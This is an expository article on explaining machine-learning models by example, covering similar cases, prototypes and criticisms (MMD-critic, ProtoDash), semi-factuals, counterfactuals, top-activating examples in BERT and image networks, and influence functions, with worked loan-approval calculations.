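# Explaining machine-learning models by example: representative cases, SP-LIME and counterfactuals

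## What an explanation by example is and which question each kind answers

An explanation by example accounts for a machine-learning model's behaviour by showing a person cases, such as loan records, documents or images. Most other methods in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make models understandable to people, produce something more abstract, such as a list of weighted factors, a set of rules or a simplified copy of the model. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) defines an explanation by example by its format alone, as a data point or a piece of one, such as a crop from a photograph. This leaves the example's meaning open, because the same past loan record can serve as a precedent, a typical case or the cause of a mistake, and it explains little until the reader knows which.

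Suppose a bank's model rejects an application for a $20,000 loan. The applicant wants to know what would have to be different for the bank to approve it. The loan officer, who has to justify the decision, wants to see similar past applications and how they turned out. A developer who suspects an error looks for the training records that caused it. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves overall.

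Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, use much the same bank scenario to organise an open-source toolkit of explanation methods. They show the loan officer similar past applicants, and give the refused applicant a method that finds which features to change. Their bank executive, who wants the general picture, gets a simpler substitute model rather than an example. Other kinds of explanation can also answer each of these questions, and these alternatives are probably strongest for the auditor's question.

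### Basic terms

Each application is an instance, meaning one input to a model. Its features are the properties the model uses, such as income, amount requested and credit score. The bank's model is a classifier, which assigns every instance to one of a fixed set of classes, here approval and refusal. Developers fit a classifier to training data, which are past instances with known outcomes, and check it on test data held back from the fitting. If each feature is one dimension of a space, every application is a point in that space, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's output changes from one class to another.

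Nearly all the methods need some measure of how alike two instances are. A distance is a number that grows with the difference between them. The simplest is Euclidean distance, d(x, x′) = √Σ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)², where j runs over the features. It depends on how the features are scaled, so income in dollars will outweigh age in years unless someone rescales them. A kernel measures similarity instead. One common kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), equals 1 for identical instances and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ. Methods that return several cases often choose them by greedy selection, which adds at each step the case that improves the set most. This is fast, but an early pick stays even when later picks make it redundant.

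Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs without seeing its inner workings. An outside auditor may have only this access. Some methods also need the model's internals, such as its weights or the gradients of its training loss. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, measure it as the gap between the model's output for an instance and the output that the explanation implies. Examples alone don't imply an output, so measuring their faithfulness requires a rule for deriving one from them. The simplest rule they consider is to average the examples' values, and a refinement gives more weight to the examples most similar to the instance. Real readers may use a different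 rule, so the score depends partly on an assumption about how people read examples.

### The kinds of example

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of questions that users ask about AI systems and discussed it with 20 design practitioners at IBM. Four of the question types apply to the refused loan: "why", "why not" (why the model didn't give another output), "how to be that" (what change would produce a different output) and "how to still be this" (what change would keep the output the same). They match representative examples to "why" and "how to still be this", and counterfactual examples to "why", "why not" and "how to be that". These two kinds of example don't cover the developer's or the auditor's question, so a fuller list needs six kinds.

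A similar case is a real record close to the refused application. A prototype is a real instance chosen as typical of the data or of a class. A criticism is a real instance that the prototypes represent badly, such as a refused applicant with an unusually high income. An influential instance is a training example whose removal or reweighting would noticeably change the model or a prediction. A counterfactual example is an altered version of the application that the model would approve, and a semi-factual is an altered version that it would still refuse. For the auditor, the SP-LIME method picks a few instances whose individual explanations together cover the features most important to the model.

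| Kind | Question about the refused loan | Scope | Real or generated | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar case | Which past applications resemble this one? | Local | Real | Training data; also internals or outputs if the distance is to reflect the model |
| Prototype and criticism | What does a typical refusal look like, and which refusals are odd? | Global | Real | Training data, often without the model |
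| Influential instance | Which training records caused this result? | Local or global | Real | Training data, plus internals or repeated retraining |
| Counterfactual | What would have to differ for approval? | Local | Usually generated, sometimes a real neighbour | Outputs; some methods add gradients or training data |
| Semi-factual | What could change and still leave a refusal? | Local | Either | Outputs, usually with training data |
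| Picked set of explained predictions | How does the model behave overall? | Global, from local explanations | Real | Outputs and a pool of instances |

These kinds of example can overlap. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explanations aimed at lay users, defines a similar example as one that shares the instance's features, whatever its prediction, and a counterfactual example as one that shares the features but has a different prediction. An approved applicant who closely resembles the refused one fits both definitions. Poché and colleagues regard this as a practical problem because people take similar cases as support for a decision, and a similar case with a different prediction confuses them. A simple remedy is to show the model's prediction beside every case, along with the recorded outcome where the two differ.

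### Semi-factuals

Counterfactuals and semi-factuals are both searches that start from the instance to be explained, x. In the formulation of Poché and colleagues, with h for the model:

- Counterfactual: the x′ that minimises dist(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x).
- Semi-factual: the x′ that maximises dist(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = h(x).

A literal search for a semi-factual would return the most unusual refused applicant on file. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, therefore ask for a large change in one key feature, with the other features roughly equal and the resulting case still plausible. For example, a refused applicant might be told that the bank would still refuse her even if she doubled her income.

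Their survey traces the idea to 2004 work by Doyle and colleagues on *a fortiori* cases. To justify discharging a patient with a moderate temperature, it is more convincing to cite a patient with a much higher temperature who also went home than to cite one with the same temperature. The method needed hand-written scores for how convincing each difference was, and in one user test the researchers had to redefine them halfway through. In 2006 Cummins and Bridge avoided these scores by finding the nearest case of the other class, then choosing the case most similar to it from the query's own class. Stricter variants require the chosen case to lie between the query and that nearest case.

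These approaches differ on how close a case should be to the decision boundary. Doyle and colleagues thought cases near it are less convincing because they are more likely to be outliers in their class, whereas most later methods look for a case as close to it as possible. A case near the boundary shows how far the input can change before the prediction changes, but only in that direction. Poché and colleagues warn that a straight line from a semi-factual to a counterfactual may cross the boundary several times, so even using both can give a wrong idea of where it lies.

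Semi-factuals also affect people differently from counterfactuals. In experiments by McCloy and Byrne, which Aryal and Keane review, participants read about Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. They saw his choice as more of a cause when they considered that he would have been fine with something else, and as less of one when they considered that he would have reacted even to the banana split. Other work in the survey found that semi-factuals dissuade people from questioning an outcome. If a bank tells a refused applicant only that half the amount would also fail, the statement is true and possibly useful, since it suggests looking at something other than the amount. But it doesn't tell her what to change, and it may discourage her from asking.

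The same form can give an approved applicant good news. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) imagine Mark, who has a credit score of 550 and gets a $20,000 loan. The bank would have approved him even if he had asked for $65,000, but not if he had asked for $70,000. To explain why, their method searches for a plausible instance with the same output and a large change in the key feature. It then moves in steps from the original to that instance, tracking how much each feature contributes to the prediction. As the loan amount rises, its contribution to approval weakens. The method identifies the other feature whose contribution strengthens most, which here is the credit score.

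In their user study, 15 people each judged 32 loan scenarios and picked the version with the added reason as more useful in 69% of approvals and 80% of refusals. This is weak evidence because so few people took part and the preferred text was simply the other text plus a reason. The study also didn't test whether the preferred text helped participants predict what the model would do. The method departs from the 2023 survey, which said the unchanged outcome should not depend on subtle interactions with other features. In the 2026 paper, the influence of an unmentioned feature is what a semi-factual should bring out.

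### Origins in precedent and contrast

Explaining by cases is older than the present interest in XAI. Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI, solves a new problem by retrieving the most similar past case, reusing its solution, revising it where necessary and retaining the result. The system can explain its answer with little extra work by showing the case it used. A neural network doesn't retrieve a case to make its prediction, so it has none to show. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, found that researchers had been pairing networks with case retrieval since 1999, using the network to make the prediction and the retrieved cases to explain it. The literature was scattered, and a search through 1,102 results turned up 21 distinct systems of this type.

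Case-based reasoning also supplied the forerunner of the counterfactual, the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest recorded case with a different outcome. It is appealing because it really happened. To find out how often such neighbours are close enough to be useful, Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, paired cases of different classes in 20 standard datasets and counted the features on which each pair differed. In nearly all the datasets, pairs with only one or two differences made up less than 1% of the total. This percentage can exaggerate the shortage because it is a share of pairs rather than of cases. In a dataset on blood alcohol, 1.5% of 19 million pairs still leaves dozens of close neighbours per case on average. But the shortage is real in the German credit data, where the rounded percentage allows for fewer than 200 such pairs among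 914 applications. This scarcity is a main reason for generating counterfactuals instead of looking them up.

Philosophers who study explanation make the same comparison. Many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and the answer depends on the "that", which philosophers call the foil. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of Smith, who contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis, while Jones did not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones had none. Similarly, a low income does not explain why the bank refused one applicant rather than another if their incomes were equally low. Lipton adds that we would ideally compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed well, but nobody can observe that world, so we use Jones, a similar man, as a stand-in.

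A nearest unlike neighbour is a similar person who received a different decision. Anyone with black-box access to the model can make a better comparison by resubmitting the applicant's own record with one entry changed and reading the output. This shows only how the model responds, not what else in her life would change if she raised her income.

Tim Miller brought this literature into AI with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which argues that people ask for contrastive explanations even when they leave the foil unspoken. Some philosophers he cites disagree and hold that plain curiosity about a fact needs no foil. Software has to identify the unspoken foil, which is harder when there are more than two possible outcomes. If a bank can only approve or refuse a loan, approval is the obvious foil to refusal, but if it can also offer a smaller loan or refer the case to a human,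 there are several possible foils, and each may call for a different example. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) reports that legal software usually picks the most similar precedent when the user names no contrast case.

### Explaining the data and explaining the model

Some of these methods do not use the model. A prototype computed only from the bank's training records, or a nearest neighbour found by plain Euclidean distance, would stay the same if the bank replaced its classifier with a different one trained on the same records. Such examples describe the data, so they can show a loan officer what past refusals looked like, but they are not evidence of what the classifier relied on.

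Explanations by example can take the model into account in several ways. The simplest is to run the selected prototypes and criticisms through it and look for wrong outputs. Another is to change how the distance between instances is measured. Poché and colleagues describe methods that compare instances by their activations in a network's last hidden layer, and others that weight each feature by its importance to the network. One of the early weighting schemes that Keane and Kenny review sets a feature to zero, records how much the network's prediction changes, and averages the result over the training set. The neighbours then depend on the model and on how well the chosen layer or weights capture it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists this dependence among the main limits of example-based methods for tissue images, along with the difficulty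 of generating biologically possible counterfactual tissue.

The same algorithm can explain either a dataset or a model, depending on whether the model's outputs or internals were used to select the examples. For instance, the toolkit of Arya and colleagues lists ProtoDash, which selects representative records, as a way to explain datasets, but they also recommend it to a loan officer who wants to check a model's decision.

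Even a selection that uses the model can fail if the nearest available case is far from the target case. Zhang and colleagues study house prices, where a comparable house may differ from the target in size, quality and location at once, and a reader cannot tell how those differences jointly affect the model's predicted price. They adapt an approach from property valuation, changing the comparable house towards the target in small steps, ideally one attribute at a time, and fitting the price at each step to the model's output. In their tests, this followed the model more closely than unadjusted examples or examples adjusted along a straight line.

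## Choosing similar, typical and atypical cases from the data

### Nearest neighbours for one prediction

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the training instances closest to the one that someone has asked about. For the refused loan, a program computes the distance from the application to every past application, sorts the results and shows the loan officer the first few records. The hard part is choosing what to measure the distance on. Poché and colleagues set out three main options for two instances x and x′:

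- Raw inputs: ‖x − x′‖, the difference between the records themselves, such as their incomes and ages.
- Last hidden layer: ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖, where a(x) lists the activations, the numbers that a neural network computes one step before its output.
- Attribution vectors: ‖c(x) − c(x′)‖, where c(x) lists how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction for x.

Only the last two use numbers that the model computes, so only they can reveal anything about it.

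In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested whether similarity measures reflect the trained model. They ranked the training instances by similarity to a test instance, once using the trained model and once using a copy with random weights, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A measure that reflects the model should give a correlation near zero, because the random copy has learned nothing. Distance on raw inputs always gives a correlation of 1, because it doesn't depend on the model. Distance on the last hidden layer passed on all six of their datasets, which covered images, text and tables. Distance on all the hidden layers joined together failed on some datasets, where the two rankings stayed similar. The early layers of a network, even a random one, probably preserve much of the layout of the inputs.

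Passing this test shows only that the neighbours depend on the model. Hanawa and colleagues also checked whether the neighbours would make sense to a reader. On average, the nearest training instance belonged to the predicted class in 62% of cases when they compared raw inputs, and in 88% when they compared activations in the last hidden layer. They then merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained models on the merged classes, and checked whether the nearest neighbour came from the same original class. The last hidden layer did no better than raw inputs on this test, at 63% against 64%. These models were trained only to separate the two large classes, so the last layer may have lost some finer detail. In the same way, a network that only approves or refuses loans might produce similar activations for two people it refused for quite different reasons.

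Attribution vectors could separate those two people. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that multiplies each activation by the weight connecting it to the predicted class. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, and only the first affects the refusal score, with a weight of 2. The refused application has activations (1, 0), and two past applications have (1, 3) and (0, 0). The second past application is closer in activations, at a distance of 1 rather than 3. The contributions are (2, 0) for the refused application and (2, 0) and (0, 0) for the past ones. The first past application is now an exact match, because it differed only in the unit that doesn't affect the refusal score.

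In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) found that this weighting worked better than the other feature-weighting methods they tried. Hanawa and colleagues did not test attribution vectors, so the two sets of results don't show whether contributions work better than plain activations. Poché and colleagues add that researchers dispute how well attributions capture a network's workings, and the same doubt applies to neighbours chosen by attribution.

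The formula for comparing two vectors also affects which examples are chosen. Hanawa and colleagues found that unnormalised dot products tend to favour training instances with very long vectors, so the same few images can come back for unrelated queries. Cosine similarity avoids this by dividing by the vectors' lengths. A developer can check for this problem by counting how often each training record appears as a neighbour over a few hundred queries.

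Their best measure was the cosine similarity between loss gradients, which compares the directions in which two instances would move the model's weights during training. It matched the predicted class in 99.6% of cases and the original class in 75%. The gradient is computed from the class label as well as the input, which makes the 99.6% less impressive.

Neighbours can help a developer trace an error. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example in which a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the nearest training images are digits that look like a 6 but are labelled "0". That is a good reason to check the labels, but it doesn't prove that those images caused the error. That depends on how they influenced training.

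Typical cases can be more useful than the closest ones. When a network misreads an odd-looking 6, the nearest examples in the data may be equally odd, which makes the mistake look reasonable. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) found that people who could not read Kannada, an Indian script, spotted a model's errors better when shown examples typical of the predicted class than when shown the nearest ones.

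### Prototypes and criticisms with MMD-critic

Someone asking about a whole dataset also needs typical cases, or prototypes. Clustering methods such as k-medoids, which picks a central instance for each cluster, had long provided them. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, and that people also need to see what the prototypes leave out. Their method, MMD-critic, selects prototypes first and then criticisms, the cases that the prototypes represent poorly.

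MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two collections of instances. A kernel in effect turns each instance into a vector, and MMD is the distance between the average vectors of the two collections. Its square can be worked out from the kernel values alone. For n data points x and m prototypes z, with each sum running over all pairs:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

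The first term is the average similarity within the data, which stays the same whichever prototypes the method picks. Making MMD² small therefore means making this score large:

J = 2 × (average similarity between data and prototypes) − (average similarity among the prototypes)

The first part rewards prototypes that resemble many instances, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. Checking every possible set would take too long, so MMD-critic uses greedy selection with J as the score.

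Suppose the data points are 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). Points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.607, points two units apart have 0.135, and the point at 10 has almost no similarity to the rest. The point at 1 has an average similarity to the data of (0.607 + 1 + 0.607 + 0)/4 = 0.553, counting its similarity of 1 to itself. With a single prototype, J is twice this average minus 1, which gives 0.107. The other points score below zero, so 1 is the first prototype.

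To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares how similar a point is to the data and to the prototypes:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

A positive value means the prototypes under-represent the area around x, and a negative value means they over-represent it. At 10 the value is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, and at 0 and 2 it is 0.435 − 0.607, or about −0.17. MMD-critic ranks the remaining instances by the absolute size of f, so it chooses 10 as the criticism.

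| Point | Average similarity to the data | J as the only prototype | Witness value once 1 is the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.435 | −0.129 | −0.171 |
| 1 | 0.553 | 0.107 | (prototype) |
| 2 | 0.435 | −0.129 | −0.171 |
| 10 | 0.250 | −0.500 | 0.250 |

If the method ranked instances by the witness function f alone, it might return several near-copies of the same oddity. It therefore chooses the set of criticisms C that maximises the sum of |f| plus log det K, where K is the table of kernel values between the members of C. For two criticisms with similarity s, log det K is log(1 − s²), which is 0 for completely dissimilar instances, about −1 when s is 0.8, and minus infinity for duplicates. With this kernel |f| is never more than 1, so adding a second criticism with a similarity above 0.8 to the first always lowers the total.

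Greedy selection guarantees the quality of its result if the kernel meets certain conditions. Jitkrittum (2017) lists them in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of seminar slides on the paper. One is that each instance's similarities to all the others must add up to less than its similarity to itself. The four-point example breaks this condition, since the similarities of the point 1 to its neighbours add up to 1.21. On a large dataset, only a very narrow kernel could satisfy it, and with such a kernel hardly any two instances count as similar. A kernel that is useful for summarising data will therefore probably lack the guarantee.

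Kim and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits and photographs. They classified new digit images by their nearest prototype and got error rates comparable to or better than those of other prototype methods, with the clearest advantage when prototypes were few. For photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Each photograph was represented by 2,048 numbers from an existing neural network, so "typical" here means typical in that network's representation. Jitkrittum asks how much the results depend on that representation.

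They also ran a pilot study with four participants, all men, although slides by Kim and colleagues give the number as three. In each question, participants saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and chose the group that a new image belonged to. Each participant answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. Every participant saw the groups in four ways, in a balanced order: as a full set of 100 images per species, as prototypes only, as prototypes with criticisms, or as a random sample. The last three used equal numbers of images.

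| What participants saw | Correct answers (standard deviation) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 |
| All images | 56% (33) | 1.86 |
| Random sample | 55% (38) | 1.31 |

Guessing would give about 17%. The results suggest that chosen examples work better than random ones, but the study is far too small to show that criticisms help. It had at most 72 scored answers across the four conditions, and the 12.5-point gain from adding criticisms is small compared with the spread in scores. Participants also took longer with criticisms than with prototypes alone. The task measured how well people understood groups of images and did not involve predicting a model's output.

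### Weighted prototypes and model-based similarity

MMD-critic gives every prototype equal weight, which can misrepresent the data. In the four-point example, a second prototype would be 10. The summary would then give 1 and 10 equal weight, although three of the four points lie around 1.

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) fixes this by giving each prototype its own weight. It requires the weights to be zero or more, so that a reader can take each one as a measure of importance. In the example, the best weights are 0.55 for the point at 1 and 0.25 for the point at 10, a ratio of about two to one. The squared discrepancy between prototypes and data falls from 0.115 with equal weights to 0.050.

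ProtoDash chooses prototypes one at a time. For each remaining candidate, it computes the average similarity to the data minus the weighted similarity to the prototypes chosen so far. It adds the candidate with the highest value, then recalculates all the weights. The value being maximized is a weighted version of the witness function, so ProtoDash would next add the kind of instance that MMD-critic would flag as under-represented. Whether 10 counts as a criticism or a prototype depends largely on how many prototypes the user asks for, and Kim and colleagues left the choice of that number to future work.

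The method works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, including the one in the example, and has its own, weaker guarantee. A slower version, ProtoGreedy, solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the best candidate. Gurumoorthy and colleagues found that the two performed almost identically in practice.

ProtoDash can also select prototypes from one dataset to represent another. A bank could use it to find the old applications that best represent this year's applicants. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits by gradually changing the target set from a mixture of digits to a single digit. As they did, ProtoDash chose more examples of that digit and gave them more weight. They also applied it to 40 public health questionnaires, linking each to the one whose records best represented it. They interpret one link as showing that early childhood has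 the largest effect on income, and cite a separate study in support. ProtoDash only measures how well one set of records represents another, so any causal claim has to rest on the other study.

The bank's own model, which has so far played no part in choosing prototypes, can supply the similarity measure. Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest*, take this approach with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each tree sorts instances into end groups called leaves. In the simplest version, the similarity of two instances is the share of trees that put them in the same leaf, so two applicants with different incomes count as similar if the forest rarely separates them. Yampolsky and colleagues use a refined version of this measure to choose prototypes, then put it into the witness function to find criticisms.

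### Examples that most activate a unit

Researchers also use examples to work out what a single part of a network responds to. They run a large dataset through the network, record how strongly one unit activates on each input, and look at the inputs with the highest values. If the top ten sentences all mention music, they might label the unit a music detector. They can also apply the method to a group of units or to a direction, which is a weighted combination of units.

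In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Someone who had looked at only one of these sources would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron the wrong label.

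To find out how common this was, they took 624,712 sentences from four sources and selected 25 neurons at random. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction or sentences drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random draws. Across the four sources, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

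The random directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did, even though nobody had any reason to think those directions stood for a concept. A clear pattern in a unit's top ten examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit encodes the concept the pattern suggests.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to several causes. BERT places sentences with similar content close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other. The four sources also occupy different regions of BERT's space, so each has a different cluster at the far end of the same direction. People also see patterns too readily, and some annotators found them far more often than others. Unusual sentences add to the problem, since the most isolated 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of the top places, but the illusion remained after they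 were removed.

Some directions do have a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within any one source, this held for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four sources. That is still much more than chance would produce across four sources, but most of the trends in one source did not carry over to all the others.

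Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, got more encouraging results with images. They studied feature maps, which are groups of units that apply the same detector across a picture, in a network trained on photographs. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a feature map, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In an experiment with ten people, participants were right 92% of the time when they saw real photographs and 82% of the time when they saw synthetic images, which an algorithm had generated to maximize activation.

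A second experiment, with 23 people, tested how many examples to show. Accuracy was 73% with only one strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants. Feature maps that earlier researchers had picked out as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

These results do not rule out the illusion found in BERT. The new photographs came from the same dataset as the examples, so a description that held only for that dataset would still have led to correct answers. The photographs also activated the feature map either very strongly or very weakly. A participant who can tell these two groups apart may still not know how the feature map responds to the pictures in between, which are the majority.

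Researchers now also use top-activating examples to label features from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks trained to represent a model's activations with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The figures for BERT's neurons and random directions don't transfer directly to these features, but researchers should check labels in the same way, by testing them on a second dataset, including examples with middling activation, and comparing the results with those from random directions.

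### Faults and how to detect them

Every method in this section depends on how it measures similarity, and a reader who sees only the chosen cases can't tell how much the measure affected the selection. If the kernel in the four-point example is ten times as wide, exp(−(x − y)²/200), the first prototype is 2 instead of 1. The largest witness value in absolute size is −0.085, at 0, compared with 0.024 at 10, so the criticism moves from the outlier to a point in the main group. A kernel a tenth as wide as the original makes all four points equally dissimilar, leaving no reason to choose one over another. The simplest check is to repeat the selection with several widths, and with a different representation of the data if there is one, and see which cases are selected repeatedly.

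The selection can also change when the data change only by chance. Williamson and Henderson (2020), in *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets*, drew two random samples of 250 photographs from the same collection of 1990s American school yearbooks and chose weighted prototypes for each. The two sets of prototypes had no photograph in common, so someone comparing them could easily conclude that the samples came from different populations. Williamson and Henderson therefore use one shared set of prototypes for all the datasets and let only the weights differ. A photograph with a high weight in one dataset and a low weight in another then indicates a difference between the datasets.

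Rare groups are easy to miss. Suppose the four-point dataset grows to 100 records, with 33 each at 0, 1 and 2 and one at 10. The first prototype is still 1, but the witness value at 10 drops from 0.25 to 0.01. At 0 and 2 it is −0.03, and at the remaining copies of 1 it is −0.27. Ranked by absolute size, the best criticism is a duplicate of the prototype, and the outlier comes last. Yampolsky and colleagues rank by the signed value instead, which would put 10 first, because it is the only point the prototypes under-represent. When MMD-critic returns criticisms that look much like the prototypes, the signs of their witness values are worth checking.

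If the data include group membership, such as age band or region, an auditor can count the selected cases from each group and compare the groups' average witness values. Without such records, the auditor can list the instances furthest from every selected case and inspect them by hand. Neither check will reveal a group that is missing from the data.

Readers may also misunderstand why two cases count as similar. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may think the colour matters when the model relies on the shape. Showing several neighbours of different colours would make this mistake less likely. A developer can test whether colour matters by changing only the colour of the query and repeating the search. If the same neighbours come back, colour had little to do with the match. Asking readers what they think the cases have in common can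 also reveal whether they have misread them.

Finally, using real examples can reveal private information about people. The yearbook study prints the faces of former students as its prototypes. A refused applicant who is shown the nearest approved application as an explanation sees another customer's income, debts and credit score. Even with the name removed, someone who knows the customer could recognise them from the combination of details. Criticisms carry a higher risk than prototypes because the method picks them for being unusual. If a public service returns a neighbour from the training data for every query, someone could collect a large part of that data by submitting enough made-up applications.

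Before showing a record, the bank can count how many others share the same combination of visible details. If few or none do, it can replace exact values with ranges, choose a less distinctive case, or show the record only to staff who already have access to it. A generated example would reduce the risk further, but it would not be evidence of how the bank treated an actual applicant.

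## Finding the training examples that changed a prediction

Training-data attribution means tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. A training image can resemble a digit the model misread without having caused the mistake. The direct way to test whether it did is to delete the image, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. This change is called the image's leave-one-out influence.

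Let L(z, θ) be the loss, a number for how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n training examples. If θ̂₋z stands for the parameters it would reach without z, the influence of z on a test case t is:

L(t, θ̂₋z) − L(t, θ̂)

A positive value means that the loss on t rises when z is removed, so training on z improved the prediction for t. Computing this for every training example means retraining the model once per example. A bank with 50,000 past applications and a model that trains in ten minutes would need almost a year.

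### Estimating the change without retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics into machine learning. Instead of deleting z, they ask what happens if its weight in the training loss changes by a tiny amount ε. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss R, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. The derivation has four steps:

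1. The new parameters θ_ε minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), so the slope there is zero: ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
2. The old parameters minimised R, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0. For a small ε, the slope of R at the new parameters is therefore about H(θ_ε − θ̂). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how quickly the slope changes.
3. Solving for the shift gives θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
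4. Setting ε to −1/n and multiplying by the slope of the test loss gives the estimated influence: (1/n) ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) describes how strongly z pulls on the parameters and in which direction. The pull is weak if the model already fits z well. The inverse Hessian describes how far the parameters move in response. They move less where many other examples constrain them, so a record from a small, unusual group can have a large influence. The gradient for t then determines whether that movement affects the prediction in question.

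A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid building it. For each test case, they approximate H⁻¹∇L(t, θ̂) once, using a procedure that only multiplies the Hessian by vectors, and then take the dot product of the result with each training example's loss gradient.

### A case with one parameter

Suppose a bank uses three past loans to fit a model that predicts loan size as θ times the customer's income. With the loss ½(y − θx)², where x is income and y is the loan size, the best θ is Σxy/Σx² = 24/6 = 4. The gradient of the loss for one record is −x(y − θx), and the Hessian of the average loss is the mean of x², which is 2. For a new customer with an income of 1, the prediction is θ itself.

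| Record | Income | Loan | Gradient | Estimated change in θ if deleted | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| B | 1 | 5 | −1 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| C | 2 | 9 | −2 | −0.33 | −1.00 |

The estimates have the right signs but the wrong order, with A as the most influential record instead of C. This happens because the formula keeps the Hessian fixed, although deleting C removes two thirds of Σx². In this model, the estimate always equals the true change multiplied by 1 − x²/Σx², where x²/Σx² is the record's leverage. Leverage is usually tiny in a large dataset. If the bank had 100 copies of each record, the estimate for deleting one copy of C would be within 1% of the true change.

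With 100 copies of C in the data, deleting one moves θ by only 0.003, but deleting all of them still moves it by 1. Adding up the 100 separate estimates gives only 0.33. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term for such groups, which brought the estimates closer to the true effect in linear models. A developer who finds no influential record should still try deleting near-duplicates together.

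### What influence scores can uncover

Koh and Liang tested whether the scores could locate a known fault. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 young children, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmitted children and one who was not, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have exposed the fault, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that identified children.

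Influential training examples can look nothing like the test case. When an image classifier correctly recognised a fish, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. A nearest-neighbour search on the pixels would not have returned them.

The scores also help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails and ranked each email by its influence on its own loss. Checking emails in that order uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

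### Cheaper scores from gradients

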